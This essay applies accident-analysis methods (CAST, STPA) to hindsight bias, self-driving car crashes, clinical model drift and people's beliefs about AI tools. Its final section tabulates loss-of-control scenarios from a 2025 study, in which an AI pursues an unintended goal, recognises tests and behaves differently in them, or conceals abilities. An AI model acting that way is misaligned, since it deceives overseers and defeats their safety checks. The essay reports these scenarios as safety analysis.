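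More than 800 scholarly publications have since addressed hindsight bias, according to the 2012 review. That number does not measure how strongly the bias affects accident investigators, who have more time and better records than Fischhoff's readers. But their expertise may not protect them, because *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) concludes that overconfidence in one's knowledge increases the bias, while well-calibrated confidence reduces it.

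Leveson, following Dekker, lists several effects on investigations. Investigators overestimate how well people could have foreseen the outcome and misjudge how prominent a piece of data was at the time. They also give too much weight to broken rules. Practice always differs somewhat from written procedures, and the difference almost never leads to trouble, but after an accident it looks like a cause.

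### Local rationality

Leveson's remedy is to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. This relies on local rationality, the idea that people do what is reasonable given what they know, what they want, and their limited time and attention. A passage reproduced on a pilots' forum under the heading *Norfolk Island Ditching ATSB Report* traces the idea to Herbert Simon (1969) and to David Woods and colleagues (1994).

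The engineer Jens Rasmussen applied similar reasoning to organisations. He argued that most decisions are sound given the local budgets, deadlines and incentives people face, but that several sound decisions can be dangerous together. In 2002, for example, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an air traffic controller and the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the controller and the other its automatic system. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

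The forum passage calls local rationality an empirical regularity, but it also says that people's actions must make sense to them because "otherwise they would not do it". Taken literally, this claim is almost a definition, so no accident could contradict it. The claim also ignores slips, such as reaching for one switch and pressing the one beside it. Local rationality seems more useful as a rule that investigators should look for a person's reasons before concluding that there were none.

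### A tank that overflowed

Leveson's main example of hindsight bias is a real report on a chemical tank that overflowed and injured several workers. A control room operator opened a valve remotely to fill the tank, but the flow meter showed no flow. A second operator, working outside, checked the tank's manual valves and saw no flow either. After another attempt, the control room operator commanded the valve to close. Twelve minutes later a high-level alarm sounded. He acknowledged it and turned to an important alarm from another part of the plant. A few minutes later the tank overflowed.

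To avoid hindsight bias, Leveson recommends working out the operator's process model at each decision, variable by variable. The table does this for the moment when the high-level alarm sounded.

| Variable | What the operator believed | His evidence | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | Closed | He had commanded it to close, and the panel showed it as closed | Open |
| Flow into the tank | None | The flow meter showed none, and his colleague had seen none | Liquid was flowing in |
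| Level | Below 7.5 feet | The alarm for that level had not sounded | About 8.5 feet |
| High-level alarm | False | It gave a false alarm about once a month and had never signalled a serious problem | Genuine |

The panel showed the command that had been sent, as the light at Three Mile Island did. The 7.5-foot alarm was broken. The instrument that fed it had been unreliable for a year and a half, although the plant had supposedly repaired it two weeks earlier.

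The official report judged the operator when it concluded that the evidence "should have been sufficient to give the control room operator a clear indication" that the tank was filling. A sentence that follows Leveson's advice might read, "The operator believed that the tank was not filling, because the panel showed the valve as closed, the flow meter showed no flow and the 7.5-foot alarm had not sounded." This version identifies three pieces of equipment that someone can fix. The official report recommended reinforcing the operators' duty to respond to alarms, while Leveson suggests better feedback on the valve's position, the flow and the level.

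The investigators also said that the operator could have called up trend data that would have revealed the flow. Leveson uses Dekker's distinction between available and observable data. The trend data were available in the system, but the operator had no reason to look for them while he was dealing with another alarm.

In *They Should Have …*, a chapter of his guide to understanding human error, Dekker objects to phrases such as "they could have" and "they failed to" because they describe things that did not happen. This cannot be a reason to avoid all counterfactuals, since Leveson's claim that a position sensor would have prevented the overflow is also one. Unlike the phrases Dekker objects to, her counterfactual supposes a change to the equipment and leaves the operator as he was, so an engineer can act on it and test it.

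### What CAST records about beliefs

In CAST, Leveson's method for analysing accidents, the analyst records each controller's responsibilities for safety, its context, its unsafe decisions and actions, and the flaws in its process model. In Leveson's worked example, a toxic release from a chemical plant, the city government had approved housing nearby. Officials believed the plant was safe because it had caused nothing worse than bad smells in 30 years, and local developers were pressing them to allow the housing.

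*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides, warns against hindsight bias, focusing on blame, and looking for a single root cause. Describing a false belief does not settle who is to blame for it. Before an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its pilots thought that "R" in the flight computer meant the radio beacon near Cali. The official report listed four causes, all failures by the crew. It classed the computer's naming convention, which differed from that of the pilots' charts, as only a contributory factor.

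A US jury later held the airline 75% responsible, the navigation data company Jeppesen 17% and the equipment maker Honeywell 8%. Leveson considers these percentages arbitrary and no help in preventing accidents. Unlike the percentages, which are a judgement, what the pilots believed about "R" is a factual question.

### One action, several explanations

After the tank overflowed, a gas alarm went off, and the operators took 31 minutes to sound the evacuation horn. The table lists four possible explanations for the delay, the first three of which are suggested by Leveson's account.

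| Possible explanation | Type | What might have shortened the delay |
|---|---|---|
| They thought the release was minor, as earlier ones had been | False belief about the gas | A detector that could measure more than 25 parts per million, where this one reached its limit |
| They knew it might be serious but did not want to evacuate the unit for nothing | Trade-off | A written rule on when to evacuate |
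| Each expected someone else to sound the horn, since any employee could | False belief about another controller | Giving one person the responsibility |
| They meant to sound it but forgot while investigating the leak | Lapse | An automatic horn |

An investigator who knows only about the delay can choose any of these explanations. The investigator then risks arguing in a circle, claiming that the operators waited because they thought the release was minor and that they must have thought so because they waited.

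A simple decision rule shows why the delay cannot settle the question. Suppose an operator sounds the horn only if

p × L > C

where p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the release is serious, L is the harm from not evacuating if it is, and C is the cost of a needless evacuation. Waiting shows only that the operator's p is no greater than C/L.

Suppose the true chance of an accident is 20%. One operator estimates it at 2% and would evacuate above 5%. Another correctly estimates it at 20% but would evacuate only above 30%. Both wait. A better gas detector would change the first operator's decision but not the second's, because only the first has a flawed process model. To explain the delay, an investigator therefore needs evidence of the operators' beliefs or priorities other than the delay itself.

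Calling a process model "flawed" can also be a judgement. Adaptive Capacity Labs, in an article on traps in accident analysis, points out that words such as "mismanaged" imply a norm that someone usually defines in hindsight. Whether a valve was open is a fact, but a controller may have many false beliefs at any time, most of them harmless, and the accident makes one of them stand out.

### Operations that end safely

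Even knowing exactly what controllers believed would not be enough to show that wrong models cause most accidents. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 operations. Controllers have a wrong model in 2,000 of them in the first case below, and in 8,000 in the second.

| | Operations | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First case:** wrong model | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| **First case:** correct model | 8,000 | 2 | 0.025% |
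| **Second case:** wrong model | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% |
| **Second case:** correct model | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |

In both cases, 80% of the accidents involve a wrong model. In the first, a wrong model makes an accident 16 times as likely. In the second, it does not change the likelihood of an accident, and wrong models are common in accidents only because they are common everywhere. Someone who studies only the ten accidents cannot tell the two cases apart.

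Even in the first case, 1,992 of the 2,000 operations with a wrong model (99.6%) end safely, so a wrong model cannot be the whole explanation of an accident. If those 2,000 operations had the same accident rate as operations with a correct model, there would be 0.5 accidents on average instead of 8. This suggests that correcting the models would prevent most of the accidents, but only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and they may not be. At the plant where the tank overflowed, the average safety-related work order was three months old. Such slow maintenance could give operators false readings and also cause accidents in other ways.

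Hindsight can produce the same 80%. Suppose that 20% of operations involve a wrong model and that wrong models have no effect on safety. About two of every ten accidents would involve a wrong model by chance. If investigators also blame a wrong model in six of the other eight, they will report one in 80% of accidents.

The chapter *Hindsight Bias* in *Behind Human Error* reports that investigators typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents in large, complex systems to "human error". Repeating this finding has built confidence that fallible people are the problem. The label "flawed process model" could become popular in the same way, without anyone having shown that flawed models make accidents more likely.

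We don't know how often controllers have the same false beliefs in routine work. Researchers could estimate this by pausing simulations of ordinary operations and asking the controllers questions, as in SAGAT. *Root Cause Analysis?*, Entropic Thoughts' summary of Leveson's CAST handbook, argues that organisations can learn as much from fewer accidents if they analyse them more deeply. This may be good advice for preventing accidents, but a few deep analyses cannot show how common the same false beliefs are in routine work.

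### Evidence of what someone believed

How much evidence an investigator needs depends on how they will use the conclusion. SAFTENG's *Nine principles for incorporating human factors into LEARNING investigations* advises organisations to act on informed judgement about people's reasons, without always waiting for hard evidence. This is sensible for a cheap improvement such as a valve position sensor, which is worth having even if the investigator was slightly wrong about what the operator believed. A claim about most accidents, or a decision to discipline someone, needs stronger evidence.

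Several kinds of evidence can make an attributed belief more than a guess:

- **Displays as they stood.** Logs and wiring diagrams can show what a panel displayed at each moment. They establish what a person could have known, but not what the person noticed.
- **Recordings.** Words spoken before the outcome are free of hindsight. The Air France 447 crew's remark about losing the speeds is much better evidence of a belief than their control inputs alone. But people often do not say what they are thinking.
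- **Past experience.** Alarm records can support or undermine a claim that operators had learned to distrust an alarm.
- **Interviews.** Leveson could only surmise some of the reasons for the decisions behind the Moerdijk explosion, because the accident report did not give them. She thinks the investigators could have asked the people involved.

Interviews can also mislead, because witnesses know the outcome and may be protecting themselves. The control room operator in the tank accident said he thought the liquid was "tickling" the high-level sensor and setting off a false alarm. That explanation does not fit well with a belief that the level was below 7.5 feet, since the alarm sounded at about 8.5 feet. He may not have noticed the conflict while handling another alarm, or he may have thought of the explanation later.

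A simulator replay can test the explanation on people who do not know the outcome. The investigators could give 20 operators the same panel, alarm history and competing alarms, and give another 20 the same setup plus the valve's true position. If 14 of the first group and 3 of the second ignored the high-level alarm, that would be good evidence that the false belief about the valve mattered. If 14 in each group ignored it, another explanation, such as distrust of the alarm, would be more likely. The replay needs to include the distractions, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out.

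The investigators should also write down their predictions before the replay. *Hindsight bias*, an online essay with the same title as the review and the book chapter, recommends this because people tend to think afterwards that their model had predicted the outcome. It quotes Fischhoff's 1982 warning that when people use the past to test their ideas about the world, underestimating how surprising it was makes the test too easy to pass.

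## What happens when a learned controller meets conditions it was not trained on?

A thermostat's designers choose what its process model contains, but a learned controller gets its model largely from data. A training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit a collection of examples. Developers usually stop adjusting the weights before release, and anyone who relies on the system after that is assuming that the world will keep resembling the examples. Nobody has to write this assumption down, so a hazard analyst can easily miss it.

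### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a hospital has a learned alarm for a disease. Let x be a patient's readings and y the correct answer, sick or healthy. The training examples have a certain mix of readings, P(x), a certain share of sick patients, P(y), and a certain chance that a patient with given readings is sick, P(y given x). Researchers distinguish shifts by which of these changes:

- **Covariate shift.** P(x) changes but P(y given x) does not. The hospital starts admitting older patients, though anyone with a given set of readings is as likely to be sick as before. The alarm may still do badly if it had few older patients to learn from.
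- **Label shift.** P(y) changes, but sick patients have the same kinds of readings as before, and so do healthy ones. The disease has simply become rarer or more common.
- **Concept drift.** P(y given x) changes. A new virus causes the same fever, for example, so the same readings now point to a different illness.

The categories overlap, because when a disease becomes more or less common, the probability that a patient with given readings has it also changes. Suppose the alarm goes off for 80% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95% of healthy ones (its specificity). The table shows what happens among 10,000 patients when the disease becomes rarer.

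| | 10% of patients are sick | 1% of patients are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 80 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 64% | 14% |

The alarm responds to each patient as before, but a doctor who learned to trust it in the first setting would now be wrong about most alarms. A hospital that knows the new disease rate can correct for this without retraining the alarm. The odds of disease fall by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99, so the odds that an alarm is correct fall by the same factor. Concept drift has no such simple correction.

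### A pedestrian outside a crossing

Designers can also build a false assumption about the world into software by hand. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the software classified each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It gave a pedestrian no goal unless there was a crosswalk nearby.

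The software could still use a pedestrian's speed and direction to predict that the person would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
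|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

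At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and had about 22 metres left, but it needed about 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. The software then delayed braking for a second, which Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms might cause needless emergency stops. The human operator, who had been streaming a television show, looked up about a second before impact and steered too late.

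The NTSB describes a design that did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. This is an incomplete process model in Leveson's sense, and there is no sign that conditions had drifted. More training examples might have improved the classification, but the software would still have discarded the object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told investigators its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied.

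### A frontal collision classified as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash in an appendix to a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, and found that the software had classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software located an impact using the position it had tracked for the object just before contact. The pedestrian was on the ground close to the car, and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.

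The classification mattered because the software would pull the car over after a side impact but keep it stopped after a frontal one. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The process model was therefore wrong about both the location of the impact and the car's position relative to a safe stopping place.

Other feedback could have corrected the first error. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and a wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The robotaxi finally stopped because its wheel sensors gave conflicting readings, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car behaved as if it were "forgetting" a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. Exponent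 found, more narrowly, that the wrong position affected the software's decision to pull over but the lost classification did not, because the software treated unidentified small objects as if they were pedestrians.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles, so at that rate it would have expected 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions. A good driving record could not have shown that the software would handle this situation.

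### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis can still lose track of relevant facts. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which an officer directing traffic signalled a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to stop. The car stopped, but after passing traffic hid the officer, it moved forward and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a shorter, consistent account. The car apparently dropped a true signal too soon, whereas Mars Polar Lander's software kept a false one for too long.

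Waymo updated the software and filed a recall in November 2026. The same day, it filed another for cars that had entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. California had already barred them from its freeways, and the state's motor vehicle department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

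A road closure changes what the car should do on a familiar stretch of road, so the car has to recognise the signs of the closure and respond to them. Waymo had recalled its cars for a related problem only months earlier. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 13 of its cars had entered freeway construction zones on three days in April and May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a flaw in the control algorithm, to "failing to recognize the construction zone", which is a flaw in the process model, or to both. By contrast, a recall for flooded roads mainly concerned the control algorithm, since Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says a car might detect the water and slow down but not stop.

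Such behaviour can be hard to correct even after the company has identified it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again before the bus had finished signalling. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry because most of the recorded incidents had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

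These cases do not show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, and Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries. The recall filings describe what the cars did but not what was in their training data. The cars may have lacked suitable training examples, or the developers may have designed the software's memory or priorities badly.

### A sepsis alarm during the pandemic

Hospitals provide clearer evidence of drift because they eventually find out which patients were ill. Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who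 did not 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model identified a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

These records predate the COVID-19 pandemic, so they show that the model did worse in a new place, not that it had got worse over time. When the pandemic reached the United States, daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). The alerts had not necessarily become less accurate, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were probably sicker.

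The University of Michigan's hospital turned off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a change known as concept drift. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data. Local training should reduce the gap between hospitals, but a hospital's own data will also go out of date.

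### Language models and their cutoff dates

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and its weights do not change in ordinary use after that. The correct answer to "May Waymo's cars use California's freeways?" changed in November 2026. A model trained on earlier text may still answer yes, and may sound just as confident as when its answer is true. This kind of change in the correct answer to the same question is called concept drift.

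A model's cutoff date can make it seem more up to date than it is. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that Meta's Llama 2, which has a 2022 cutoff, mostly answered questions with facts from around 2019. One reason may be that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training text covers the most recent months thinly. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) found that a model's effective cutoff often differs from the one its developer reports, partly because newer collections of web pages contain a lot of old text.

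Developers can give a model today's date and a search tool. The search results act as feedback but don't change the model's weights, so the model has to use the new information in place of what it learned in training. AI agents may not do this reliably during a task.

### Detecting drift

Engineers can monitor a learned system's inputs, its outputs or its errors. Only the last of these requires the correct answers, which researchers call labels. In the hospital example, the alarm goes off for 12.5% of patients when the disease is common and for 5.75% when it is rare. Staff could notice the fall without waiting for a diagnosis. If the sensitivity and specificity have not changed and p is the share of patients who are sick, then

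alarm rate = 0.05 + 0.75p

An alarm rate of 5.75% therefore gives p = 1%. But suppose the disease remains at 10% and a new variant reduces the sensitivity from 80% to 50%. The alarm rate falls to 9.5%, and the formula wrongly gives p = 6%. Staff would think the disease had become rarer when the alarm was missing half the cases. They can tell these explanations apart only if they know which patients were actually sick. If P(y given x) changes while P(x) and the outputs stay the same, no monitor of inputs or outputs can detect the change.

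The outcome labels used to check a model often arrive late. A hospital that learns outcomes after 90 days can only measure how well its model worked three months ago, and some outcomes take years. Acting on a model's alarm can also corrupt the labels. If doctors treat a patient early because of an alarm and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record may count the alarm as false.

Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect harmful shifts without labels. Subasri and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, tested this approach with models that predicted deaths, using the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor found shifts linked to the type of hospital, the source of admissions and the use of laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected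 a shift improved the model's predictions during the pandemic. The results are promising, but they come from past records in a single city, and a live system would have to cope with false alarms.

A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified form of STPA to a program that recommends hiking trails. Their first monitoring plan included nothing to ensure that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, spot problems or keep reading the notifications. The person watching for drift is also a controller and needs feedback about the model.

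### No stored value to correct

Comparing a learned system to a controller with a stale process model is useful but has limits. Schiaparelli's software stored the lander's attitude as a variable, so engineers could see that the value was wrong. Parts of the Uber and Cruise software were similar, and investigators could read from the logs how Uber's software had classified the object and how Cruise's had classified the collision. A single network trained to turn sensor readings into commands may have no such variable. What it has learned about fever, or about closed lanes, is spread across many weights that also affect its other behavior.

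An engineer therefore cannot simply replace the old value with the new one. Retraining on new examples may correct the error, but it may also change behaviour that was previously safe, so the whole system needs testing again. A learned controller also does not automatically have an "unknown" value. Many classifiers can only output classes they were trained on, and they can assign a high probability to one of them even when the input is unlike any training example.

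The distinction between a wrong model and a wrong rule also becomes harder to apply, because a single network may have no separate place where an engineer could supply accurate information. Engineers can change the input and see whether the output changes, but this shows only how the system behaves, not how it represented the process. It may be more accurate to say that the flawed process model belongs to the developers, who assumed that the training examples covered the conditions of use. An analyst can write down and check that assumption, but not a representation spread across the network's weights.

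## What do people get wrong about the AI systems they use and supervise?

People who develop, use or supervise an AI system have a process model of it. Developers, for example, may assume that their training examples match the conditions of use. In STAMP's terms, the AI system is here the controlled process and these people are its controllers. A user decides whether to accept an answer, a driver decides when to take over from a car's automation, and a company decides which safeguards a new model needs. Researchers have measured users' beliefs directly, but the evidence about drivers and companies comes mostly from accidents and hazard analyses.

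### Judging a single answer

People who ask a language model a question usually see only its answer and perhaps an explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge answers from this. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The study compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, which users normally don't see.

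The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but people's ratings scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

People also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The two models were therefore right only 50% and 55% of the time, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect better. But the choice of questions does not explain why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they answered the questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time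 and the model 39%.

The system therefore had better information about its reliability than the user received. Air France 447's pilots were in a similar position, because the computers had detected the airspeed fault but no message reported it. Without information about reliability, people used poorer cues. In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that differed in length and in how much confidence they expressed. They sensibly trusted an answer less if it began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

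Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's calculated confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, and people's judgements in this subset were better. This is promising, but nobody used a system that worked this way. The models' confidence can also be wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Moore (2026) found that more recent models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A user who accepted such a model's confidence would be misled most on hard questions, which the user is also least able to check.

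### Guessing what else a model can do

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these generalisations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

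For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change how well people expected it to answer the other. When expectations did change, software could predict the changes fairly well. Wrong answers were more likely to change expectations than right ones, and people seemed to assume that a model that fails an easy question will also fail a hard one.

People infer what else a language model can do from the answers they have seen, but this works better with human experts. Llama 2, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question that participants had become more confident it could answer. Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can therefore give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly infers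 the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic and get every answer right. A user who infers that the second can do all mathematics, and asks it 100 questions of each kind, will get 100 wrong answers out of 300.

To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them by how well their answers matched people's expectations. The score for one question is

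yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the person's estimate that it will. The weight α is larger when mistakes are more costly. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use the model if it were more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best average score (0.569 after scaling). With α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score.

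That reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the eight scores at α = 99 ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The estimates b also came from a program trained on the survey answers, not from people judging these particular models, and all eight models are now old. The more lasting result is that a model's average accuracy does not show whether people can predict where it will fail.

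### When an update makes a user's model wrong

Even if a user has learned exactly where a system fails, that knowledge may become outdated when the developer changes the system. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the people who rely on it perform worse.

Suppose a program reads 100 invoices a day, 20 of them foreign. The old version misreads every foreign invoice and reads the others correctly. The clerk has noticed this, so she checks and corrects only the foreign ones. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but a few of them are on the other invoices.

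| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign invoices read correctly (of 20) | 0 | 16 |
| Other invoices read correctly (of 80) | 80 | 74 |
| Total correct before the clerk checks | 80 | 90 |
| Total correct after she checks the foreign ones | 100 | 94 |

The program now makes half as many errors, but six wrong invoices get past the clerk each day. Bansal and colleagues measured this effect by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here that share is 74 out of 80, or 92.5%. They found that ordinary retraining often introduced errors on cases the old version had gotten right.

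An update can make a system more accurate but harder to supervise. Telling the clerk about the update would correct her process model but might not restore the old result. If the six new errors have nothing obvious in common, she would have to check every invoice to catch them all.

It is less clear how much this affects people who use chatbots, whose developers often replace the underlying models. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Vafa and colleagues followed the same people through a change of model. Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting judgements over time, because the way people generalise may change as they understand language models better.

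### Programmers' beliefs about their own speed

Users can also be wrong about how much a system helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, which evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each task.

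The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with the tools.

Doing the work hardly changed the programmers' belief about whether the AI tools saved time, probably because they lacked the right feedback. They did each task only once, either with the tools or without, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Without that comparison, someone could use a tool every day for years and not learn whether it saved time.

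The trial covered tools from the first half of 2025, and its result probably no longer holds. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
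|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both ranges in the second experiment include no change, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some people declined to take part for the same reason, and lower pay probably also discouraged participation. METR therefore thinks the true time savings are likely larger than its estimates.

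Beliefs about the tools had affected the data needed to test them. The second experiment also suggests that a false belief can become true without anyone learning anything, because the tools improve. The original programmers' estimate of a 20% saving was badly wrong in early 2025, but if the later figure for the ten who returned is right, the estimate has become roughly accurate for them.

Self-reports are still poor evidence of time saved. In reporting its own survey, METR (2026) cautioned that people in the first trial had overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points on average, and that it is hard to say how much surveys in general overstate the gains.

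People who study AI closely can make the opposite mistake and underestimate its effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected much acceleration but found that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The pace of research is not the same as the time one programmer spends on a task. Outsiders also cannot check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

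### Drivers who supervise a car

In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver needs to know where the system works, what it cannot detect and whether it is on. Drivers learn this poorly from experience because failures are rare. If the system fails on one trip in 500, about 82% of drivers will complete their first 100 trips without seeing it fail.

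In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes and thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and checks on drivers' attention. The agency then opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

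Such crashes can also happen when a driver knows that the system needs watching but looks at a phone anyway. The operator of Uber's test car, for example, watched a television show although her job was to watch the road. Better information would help drivers who misunderstand the system, but not those who understand it and still look away. A camera that checks where the driver is looking could help both.

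### What a company must know about its model

Companies that develop AI have to choose safeguards before they know everything a model can do. Two recent studies use STPA to identify the beliefs those choices depend on. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats people as the controller and a system containing an AI model as the controlled process. The table summarises the false beliefs in its loss scenarios.

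| What the people in control believe | What may be true instead | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues the goal its designers intended | Training produced a different goal, and the tests could not tell the two apart | The AI acts harmfully in a situation the tests did not cover |
| Tests have shown that the AI behaves well | The AI recognised the tests and behaved differently in them | The AI pursues other goals when nobody is likely to notice |
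| The AI lacks a particular ability | It has the ability, which emerged unexpectedly or which it concealed in tests | The safeguards suit a weaker system |
| The AI is capable enough for a job | It is not | People rely on it and it fails |
| Conditions still resemble those in training | They have changed, and monitoring has missed it | The safety procedures no longer fit the AI's behaviour |

The second row has no equivalent in the earlier accidents. The relief valve at Three Mile Island did not indicate its position, but it behaved the same whether or not someone was checking it. If an AI model can detect when it is being tested, more tests of the same kind may only strengthen a supervisor's false belief about it.

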